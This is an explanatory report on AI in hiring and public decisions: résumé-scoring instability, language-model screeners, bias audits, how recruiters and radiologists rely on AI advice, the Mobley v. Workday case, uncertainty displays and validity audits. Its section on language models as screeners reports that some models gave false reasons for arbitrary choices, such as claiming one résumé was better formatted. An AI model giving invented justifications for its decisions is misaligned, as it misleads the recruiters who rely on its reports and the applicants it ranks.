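Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but adding a LinkedIn address to a résumé changed its scores so much that correlations between the two sets ranged from 0.08 to 0.69. The sets were produced four months apart, but the delay probably explains little of the difference, because rescoring unchanged résumés after a month gave correlations above 0.96. When a résumé included a LinkedIn address, the software seemed to score the profile instead of the résumé. It also linked the profile to any email address in the document, and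 afterwards gave the same result for any document containing that email address, even an otherwise blank page. One volunteer's résumé included a referee's email address, which the software linked to the volunteer's profile. If the referee had later applied for a job, the software could have given them the volunteer's scores.

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product can count as a valid test. Strictly, instability limits validity without reducing it to zero. If two versions of a score are equally good measures, their correlation with job performance (r) can't be higher than the square root of the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.23 between versions would still allow an r of up to 0.48. But neither vendor had published a correlation with job performance, and an applicant's rank shouldn't depend on how she saved a file.

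### Language models as screeners

Castleman and colleagues tested nine language models on résumés for which they knew which candidate was better qualified. They used two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to write résumés that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions, then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications. A good screener should prefer the candidate with the additional qualifications, since the two are otherwise equally qualified.

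When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% to 93% of cases, GPT-5 in 83% to 90% and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%, depending on which model had written the résumés. The models could also decline to choose, and most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were of that type, so its low accuracy does not show that it was guessing. Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rarely picked the worse candidate.

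Some models were much worse than others at recognising a tie. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose between equally qualified candidates only 18% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5. The researchers found that some models gave false reasons for an arbitrary choice, such as claiming that one résumé was better formatted when the formatting was similar. With anonymised real résumés, the share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average. Newer and larger models generally did better, and developers have since released stronger ones.

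This test measures whether a model detects an extra qualification, but the applicants with the best qualifications on paper may not do the best work. A model can therefore score well on the test and still have a low correlation with job performance (r). A model that ranked applicants perfectly by years of experience would have an r of only about 0.07.

Audits for bias have produced conflicting results. Castleman and colleagues found that many models, when choosing between equally qualified candidates, chose white men least often. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The studies used different models, jobs and signals of race, and the test itself can create a gap. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that a standard forced-choice test of nine open models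 produced an apparent gap, with one group's selection rate only 39% of another's, because of the question format and the candidates' positions. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites a study in which ChatGPT favoured whichever résumé it processed first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of candidates to guard against order effects.

### How recruiters use the advice

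People who get biased advice when screening résumés can reproduce the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified résumés were about equally good. They wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves so they could control the bias.

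For high-status jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even some participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices towards them.

These participants were much more compliant than the Dutch civil servants who ignored a teacher's low score, but the tasks were very different. The Dutch participants had a written report that contradicted the score, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had four similar résumés, so using the recommendation as a tiebreaker did not make their choices worse. If every recruiter at a firm broke ties with the same biased tool, however, the result would still be discrimination. Probably few of the participants were professional recruiters, and the researchers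 discarded about a third of the trials, some because participants had failed an attention check and others because of an error in the recommendations.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which applicants were above the threshold for mathematical ability. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate their AI was.

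Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often than recruiters given one that was 75% accurate. They also did slightly worse on a measure that combined their decisions with their confidence. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people become inattentive.

The accuracy figures suggest a different problem. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates them from the paper's regression results.

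| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the stronger AI could have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. Their harmful overrides outnumbered their helpful ones by about 11 in every 100 decisions. They may have paid less attention, but they still gave the AI too little weight. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a person who makes an effort always gets the answer right, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

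Collins also doubts that the gap between the two AI groups would replicate. It barely reached statistical significance, and the instructions described the two tools in different words as well as different numbers. Recruiters might have contributed more in a real job, where they could consider more than maths.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs at different times. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. After firms adopted the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available ended up with workers who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. This suggests that many overrides came from bias or error rather than useful private knowledge. Length of stay doesn't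 measure how well someone does the job, but turnover is a large cost in this kind of work.

### Letting an AI ask the questions

Automation may help more at an earlier stage, when employers gather information. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

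Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by people, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The increases in starting and staying are almost the same, so the extra hires seem to have been about as likely to stay as anyone else. But a month is a short time, and the result comes from one recruitment firm.

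The experiment is good evidence for automating interviews, but not for letting software choose whom to hire, because people made all the hiring decisions. Consistency is one plausible reason for the improvement. An AI interviewer can cover the same topics with every applicant, and structured interviews have more than twice the average validity of unstructured ones.

### Why weak tools survive

Some firms receive hundreds of thousands of résumés for a single posting, according to Castleman and colleagues. A firm that can't read them all may have to choose between using a weak tool and reading only the first few hundred. A large pool also makes a weak score more useful, because the firm can be more selective. In the example with an r of 0.2, hiring the top tenth raised the share of hires who were suitable from 50% to 64%, but hiring the top half would raise it only to 56%.

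The savings from AI screening are easier to see than the errors. A firm can measure hiring time within weeks, but it may never learn whether the tool picked better people. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2017 publication by the vendor HireVue, in which a company reported that AI screening had saved it more than £1 million and cut its hiring time by 90%.

Even an employer that wanted to check whether its screening scores predict job performance would struggle. It would need scores and performance data for about 190 people, hired without regard to the score, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If it had hired only applicants with scores in the top tenth, range restriction would reduce the correlation among its staff to about 0.08, and it would need about 1,100 people, which is more than most employers hire for the same job.

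A vendor could pool data from many clients to measure how well its scores predict job performance, but it has little reason to publish a low correlation. After the 2022 revision, some people who design hiring tests told Sackett and colleagues that it would be difficult to admit to clients that they had overstated the tests' value. Outsiders can test only part of what matters. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and showed that two products' scores were unstable, but they had no data on how anyone performed at work. Mandatory bias audits, such as New York City's, don't measure whether scores predict performance either, because they compare how different groups fare.

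### Who answers for a rejection?

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, mainly concerns disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). SCHUFA similarly argued that its clients made the decisions.

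The federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise, a vendor could say that employers make the decisions, even when those employers relied on the vendor to screen people out. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can still continue.

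In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. In June the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

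On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of people who had joined the age claim and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

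No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company is liable. The rulings so far establish only that a vendor can face a discrimination claim even though its customers do the hiring. How much those customers deferred to the software could become important, because a match score that recruiters ignored is unlikely to have kept anyone from getting a job.

If plaintiffs prove disparate impact by race or sex, the defendant can argue that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and evidence that the tools' results correlate with job performance would be relevant. For the age claim, the defendant need only show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

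## Experiments that show officials how uncertain a prediction is

Recruiters and caseworkers often see a score or recommendation with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong. An uncertainty display adds that information, in the hope that people will follow the model when it is probably right and use their own judgement when it isn't. In experiments, people tend to follow confident predictions more often, but their decisions don't reliably improve. Most participants have been members of the public doing online tasks, so it is unclear how far the results apply to officials.

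### Ways to show uncertainty

Suppose an employment office uses a model to predict how long each new jobseeker will take to find work, so it can offer training early to those who need it.

| Display | What a caseworker might see |
|---|---|
| Probability | 36% chance of finding work within three months |
| Range | Likely to take between two and ten months |
| Verbal warning | Low confidence: few past cases like this one |
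| Past accuracy | The model was right in 70% of past cases |
| Prediction set | Under 3 months, 3 to 6 months, or 6 to 12 months |

A statement of past accuracy describes the tool as a whole, so it can't help the caseworker tell a reliable prediction from an unreliable one. The other displays can vary from case to case. Verbal labels are easy to read but vague. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that 75% confidence counted as high in one earlier study and medium in another.

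A range can describe how much outcomes vary, as in "two to ten months", or doubt about a probability, as when a court tool puts the risk of re-arrest at "20% to 40%", perhaps because its developers had few similar cases. More data would narrow the second kind of range, but even if a man's risk were well established at 30%, nobody could say whether he would be re-arrested.

### How to make a conformal prediction set

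Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version.

Suppose the employment office wants its lists to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. It takes 19 past jobseekers whose outcomes it knows and whose records the developers did not use to train the model. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A high result means the model had rated the true outcome unlikely. The office sorts the 19 results from lowest to highest and takes the 18th as its threshold, because the method takes 90% of one more than the number of results, and 90% of 20 is 18. If the 18th result is 0.85, the list for each new jobseeker includes every answer to which the model gives a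 probability of at least 15%.

| Time to find work | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 80% | 36% |
| 3 to 6 months | 12% | 31% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 21% |
| Over 12 months | 3% | 12% |
| **Prediction set** | Under 3 months | Anything up to 12 months |

If the new jobseeker comes from the same population as the other 19, his result is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the sorted order. So at least 18 times out of 20, it will be no higher than the threshold, and the right answer will be on his list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will usually produce longer lists.

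The 90% is an average over many jobseekers and doesn't apply to Anna or Ben individually. The model estimates an 80% chance that Anna's list is right. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers still describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

The lists can also be right much less often for some groups than for jobseekers overall. If they are right for 95% of jobseekers with steady work histories, who make up four-fifths of the total, and for 70% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%. Newer methods can keep the rate at 90% within each group chosen in advance, but they need more data. The guarantee also fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones, for example because a recession begins. With only 19 past cases, the true rate could easily be several points above or below 90%, so a real office should use hundreds.

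Prediction sets are poorly suited to the yes-or-no outcomes that most tools in courts and child protection predict. If 2% of families will have the outcome, prediction sets that contain only "no" for every family will be correct for 98% of them, which meets a 90% guarantee but misses every child at risk.

### What should an official do with the list?

Hullman and colleagues' main objection is that a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is most likely, so it gives no clear guide to action. A well-calibrated probability does give a clear guide. Suppose the office should offer training to anyone with more than a 30% chance of still being out of work after six months. Ben's chance is 33% and Anna's is 8%, so only Ben should get a place. A caseworker who saw only Ben's prediction set would know that he might need more than six months, but not how likely that was.

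Some people form their own view and check whether it is on the list, while others consider only the listed answers. Clinicians in one interview study said they would use a list to rule dangerous conditions in or out. Which approach works best depends on what the person already knows. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that someone who wants to guard against the worst case should choose the action whose worst result, across all the listed answers, is least bad. This rule could suit a doctor who suspects a deadly disease. But an employment office that followed it would offer training to everyone whose list included a long spell without work, and might soon run out of training places.

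Their other objection applies to probabilities as well. A model's probability can be correct on average for people with the same recorded information, but an official may know more. If Ben's caseworker has heard that a former employer will rehire him next month, 36% is far too low, and the screen doesn't show her how much to adjust it. If officials knew only what the model uses, they would usually do best to follow it. Agencies keep officials in charge partly because they expect officials to know more, and when officials do, a calibrated probability is no longer the right number to act on.

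Hullman and colleagues reach these conclusions by analysing ideal decision-makers. They accept that real people may not use probabilities ideally either, so experiments are needed to find out whether prediction sets help in practice.

### A trial of prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 online participants. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, some saw a list of the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers set up the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

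On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with the lists. But the model's top answer was right 67% of the time on that task, and it was also more accurate than people with conformal sets at classifying names. People with help did better than the model alone only on the photos.

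The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained only one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the model giving people the answer when it was confident. No group saw the model's best answer with a probability beside it, which is the obvious alternative for an agency. The trial is good evidence that a list whose length varies with uncertainty helps people more than a list of fixed length, but it doesn't show that prediction sets are the best display.

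### Trust, behaviour and accuracy

Showing people how uncertain a prediction is can change what they say about a model without changing how often they follow it. Even when they do follow it more or less often, they may not be right more often. Experiments whose results seem to conflict have often measured different things.

The best-known early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), measured behaviour and accuracy. Its 72 online participants judged whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. After each of their 40 judgements, they could switch to the model's answer. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

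The researchers measured how often participants switched to the model's prediction, which they call "trust". When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it switched more often than those who couldn't. At lower confidence levels, the two groups differed little. The display therefore had its intended effect, but final answers were no more accurate.

This is probably because the participants had little to add to the model's predictions. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. They seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, so relying on their own judgement didn't help. But with only 36 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

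Later results are mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than AI without them, and another in which information about uncertainty reduced overreliance. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites two studies in which better-calibrated confidence did not reliably lead to better decisions.

People's stated trust in a model seems to be a poor guide to how closely they follow its predictions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed online participants a model's probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Other participants decided whether to approve loans. The researchers compared several versions of the probabilities and found no apparent difference in how much participants said they trusted the model. But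 participants' decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely with the version that corrected for how people perceive probabilities.

The correction uses a standard formula from behavioural economics, in which a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The corrected display therefore exaggerates, showing about 90% so that people will act on 79%. That may be harmless in a weather app, but a court or agency that did this would put false probabilities in people's files. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed predictions, not whether the decisions were good.

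Telling people about a model's past accuracy may not be enough to make them use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers made them much more accurate, but their accuracy was still only 49.8%. Explanations of its answers raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Judging by the statistics, only about 27 people took part, and the AI may have done worse than usual on these questions. But the result resembles that of Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters knew that their AI was 85% accurate and still overruled it too often.

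### Radiologists and AI probabilities

The largest of these experiments on professionals found that seeing an AI's probabilities did not help them on average. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether to follow up. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The researchers judged answers against the average view of five senior chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

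The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they were no more accurate overall. The probabilities made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure. The probabilities also reduced accuracy when radiologists would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong, and usually correct. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced radiologists' errors by 4%.

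The idea behind uncertainty displays is that a probability near 50% should warn the radiologist to rely on her own reading, but these radiologists moved their estimates towards it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. To see the second mistake using Bayes' rule, suppose a quarter of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 3. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%. If the AI based its prediction on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she triples the odds again, to 3 to 1, or 75%.

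The researchers' model covers both mistakes. In simplified form, it is

log odds after seeing the AI = log odds from her own reading + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

Here b is the weight she gives the AI, and the strength of its evidence is the factor by which she thinks that evidence should multiply the odds. If b is 0.5 in the example, she multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3 and ends up at 63%, which is still too high but closer to the right answer than the 75% she would get by multiplying by 3. Simply telling her to trust the AI more would raise her estimate and make it worse.

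The experiment did not compare probabilities with plain yes-or-no predictions, so radiologists might have done even worse with the latter. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, and more experience or feedback might help. As things stand, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to leave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

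Some professionals may benefit more from AI than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports that radiologists whose confidence in their own decisions better matched their accuracy gained slightly more, about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation in how well the two matched. More able radiologists gained less, by about 0.7 points.

Improving only the AI's calibration may not solve the problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* cites a proof about fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities from two predictors. Apart from trivial rules, such as always following the same predictor, no such rule can guarantee to do at least as well as the worse predictor. The paper also describes a proposal to adjust the AI's confidence based on the human's, which may reflect facts the AI lacks. To try this, an agency would need to record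 its officials' confidence.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A display can also do harm if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a caseworker investigates families whose risk is above 20%. If the screen shows 30% for families whose true risk is 15%, she will investigate families she would have left alone if she had known their true risk. The tool's AUC wouldn't reveal the problem.

Correcting the probabilities can be easy if the agency knows what happened in enough past cases. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with the share of similarly scored cases in which the outcome occurred, without reversing the ranking. This cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates of rain from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, while accuracy barely changed. A weather service observes the outcome every day, but a court can't check its probabilities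 this way for the defendants it jails, because of the selective labels problem.

Fregosi and colleagues tested how much misleading confidence labels matter. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and then showed them advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. When the label was accurate (high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice), seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the label was misleading, people often followed wrong advice labelled high confidence and ignored right advice labelled low confidence, and the gain was only 2 points.

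The researchers call the first group of cases "calibrated" and the second "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many predictions, not one. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it is 80% confident, and the study would count all of those as miscalibrated. The 20-point gain therefore shows how useful a model's confidence would be if it always separated right answers from wrong ones, which no real model can do. The experiment does suggest that people trust confidence labels too readily. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, only eight had a high label on a right answer or a low label on a wrong one. The labels were therefore almost worthless as a guide, but they still influenced participants.

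Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others, in which people made more accurate decisions when the confidence shown for an AI's advice was higher than it should have been. This makes sense if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. Inflating confidence would be dangerous in an agency where staff already follow the model too closely, and it would stop working if they learned that the figures were inflated.

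### Uncertainty about the wrong outcome

No display built from a model's own data can show that the model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of committing a crime. Police patrol one man's neighbourhood heavily and arrest two-thirds of offenders there, but only a third in the other man's. A perfectly calibrated model of arrests would give the first man a risk of 20% and the second 10%. More data would narrow the range around each figure, and a judge might feel more confident in a difference that reflects only policing.

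The same applies to conformal prediction sets, because the office calculates the threshold from recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are arrests, the guarantee covers only arrests. If the number were labeled "chance of arrest" instead of "risk", the judge would at least know what it means. Measuring how far arrests differ from crime requires evidence from outside the model, such as surveys of victims.

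### When equally accurate models disagree

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when two models are about equally accurate overall but give the same person very different predictions. A single probability doesn't show this kind of uncertainty, even if it is well calibrated. One model might place an applicant in a group of whom 5% succeed, and another in a group of whom 15% succeed. Both figures can be correct for their groups without either being her one true probability.

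The two models in the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues used the same method and types of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Their AUCs on held-out applications were 0.87 and 0.88, but the models placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average gap across all applicants was 1.5 tenths, and the models disagreed most often in the middle of the ranking.

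The researchers chose at random which model's score to show, so they could test the influence of scores without deliberately giving anyone a bad one. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (about −0.2 to 1.1) included zero. The researchers also found no consistent effect among applicants whom at least one model placed in the top fifth.

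The estimate is small, but only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the less favourable score, so a rise of one percentage point would improve their chances by about a quarter. The experiment can't rule out a rise of that size, but it does rule out deference so heavy that officers simply admit whoever the model favours.

The officers saw a single score from 1 to 10, with no probability or range and no warning that another model might give a different score. The experiment therefore shows how officers responded to arbitrary differences between scores, not how they would respond to information about uncertainty. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but ignored small differences. If they gave it little weight, a better display would be unlikely to change their decisions, but if they ignored only small differences,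 they were already allowing for some uncertainty.

The models also used the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. A display of uncertainty would have shown officers how uncertain the prediction of their colleagues' decision was, but not how well the applicant would do at university.

### The missing field trials

Lee and colleagues also review earlier field studies, including those of judges in Virginia and Kentucky and hotline staff in Allegheny County. None of the studies they describe tested an uncertainty display on officials making real decisions. Agarwal's study of radiologists comes closest, but the radiologists were reading old cases, and their answers did not affect patients.

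Officials may also overlook the information, as caseworkers in Douglas County did when their screen showed the chance of foster care beside the score. Online experiments can't show how common this is, because participants have little else to look at and researchers often pay them for correct answers. An agency that already shows scores could find out by adding a probability, or a second model's score, to a random half of its cases. It would need to compare outcomes as well as decisions, because officials may change how often they follow the model without leaving the people they serve any better off.

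## Validity audits and New York City's hiring law

An uncertainty display is useful only if the model predicts something worth knowing. A validity audit checks whether a model predicts what an agency uses it to predict, in the place where the agency uses it. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, but these compare the software's results across groups, so an employer can comply without learning whether the software picks good workers.

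### What a validity audit has to check

An audit should begin with the outcome the agency wants to predict. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an agency imagine putting one question to an oracle who knows the future. A child abuse hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares that question with the outcomes in its records, such as another call to the hotline, which is a noisy substitute for harm.

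An auditor can also test a proxy against a separate measure. Allegheny County's score predicts whether a court will remove a child from home. Coston and colleagues cite research finding that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of a hospital visit for an injury. That is better evidence that the score tracks harm than a high AUC for removals would be.

Past decisions can distort the outcome too. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. These patients had done well because hospitals often put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed that care could therefore have sent them home. A hotline model could similarly give low scores to families like those that earlier investigations had helped, and lead staff to dismiss families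 who need the same help.

The second check is whether the tool is accurate on local and recent data. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some places that use the score is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A tool's flags are right less often where the outcome is rarer, so a judge who relies on the original figures will jail too many people.

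A model may also perform worse in a new setting than its vendor reported. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but outside researchers measured 0.63.

The third check compares the model with a simple rule and with staff who don't use it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had access to 137 facts about each defendant. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two facts predicted almost as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A court might therefore be paying for a prediction it could work out by hand. The comparison with staff is easier if the agency records their judgements before it introduces the model.

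An audit should also measure how the model changes decisions and affects people. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if she is moving to another city. The number of places available also matters. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when an agency serves people strictly in order of rank, gaps between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. This can happen without any change in the model's accuracy, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss it.

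Coston and colleagues offer their questions as a sketch for later work to develop with the people who would use them. They avoid a yes-or-no checklist because it can encourage an agency to assume it will use the model once it has ticked every box.

### Seven recurring flaws

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a whole class of tools is illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise. They call it predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using that prediction to make a decision about them. The definition excludes forecasts of where crime will occur. The table lists their seven objections, with examples mostly from the paper and its authors' summary.

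| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can make reoffending more likely |
| The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | A health tool predicted patients' costs in place of their needs |
| The training data differs from the cases the tool will meet | A hiring tool learns only from people a firm has already hired |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS did little better than two facts |
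| Technical changes can't remove all differences between groups | If base rates differ, a calibrated tool can't also have equal false-flag rates |
| Letting people contest decisions uses up the promised savings | Families wrongly accused of benefit fraud in the Netherlands had no recourse |
| People change their behaviour to suit the tool | A proposed score for allocating kidneys could have discouraged patients from protecting their own |

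The researchers found 47 possible examples and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, the Allegheny score and HireVue's hiring software. They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight.

One objection is that people's decisions share most of these flaws. A judge without a risk score still relies on arrest records, still can't foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime, and may still set a bail that makes things worse. The arithmetic behind the fifth flaw applies to a judge's risk estimates as well as a model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and that governments rarely test the rules they write.

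An agency that rejects a flawed tool may return to a worse method. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If developers have to prove that a tool is harmless but nobody has to prove anything about the judges, agencies could end up using the worse method by default.

But a faulty model repeats the same mistake in every case it scores, whereas different officials make different mistakes. Developers also sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence. The flaws don't show whether a tool would do better or worse than officials would without it, but they are a good reason to demand that comparison, the third check, before an agency adopts the tool.

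### What New York's audits measure

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the audit.

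If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group it selects. If it scores them, the auditor works out what share of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = rate for the group ÷ rate for the group with the highest rate.

The auditor repeats this for combinations of sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, but many people compare the results with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice disadvantages a group.

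None of these figures depends on whether the people selected can do the job. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, half of all applicants are suitable, and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth using one of two tools. The first assigns scores at random. The second is a test whose scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance, and on which women score 0.3 standard deviations lower than men on average.

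| | Random scores | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Men above the median | 50% | 56% |
| Women above the median | 50% | 44% |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Suitable share of hires | 50% | 71% |

The random scores produce a perfect audit but are worthless for hiring, while the useful test falls just short of the four-fifths rule. A reader who saw only the two impact ratios would choose the wrong tool for finding good workers. The audit still has a purpose, because the second employer should find out why women score lower and whether the gap reflects anything about the job.

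An audit based on the median can also understate a gap. This employer hires only the top tenth, which would include 12.6% of the men and 7.4% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.59, well below the 0.79 in the audit.

In small groups, luck can have the opposite effect. If 20 people from one group apply and the tool scores everyone at random, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than eight of them will score above the median. Their ratio would then fall below 0.8 even if the rate for everyone else were exactly 50%. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but a group of 20 is that small only when the pool exceeds 1,000 people.

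*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit may examine other features of a tool, but the city's rules don't require it. The rules include a worked example in which a tool scores "culture fit" and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

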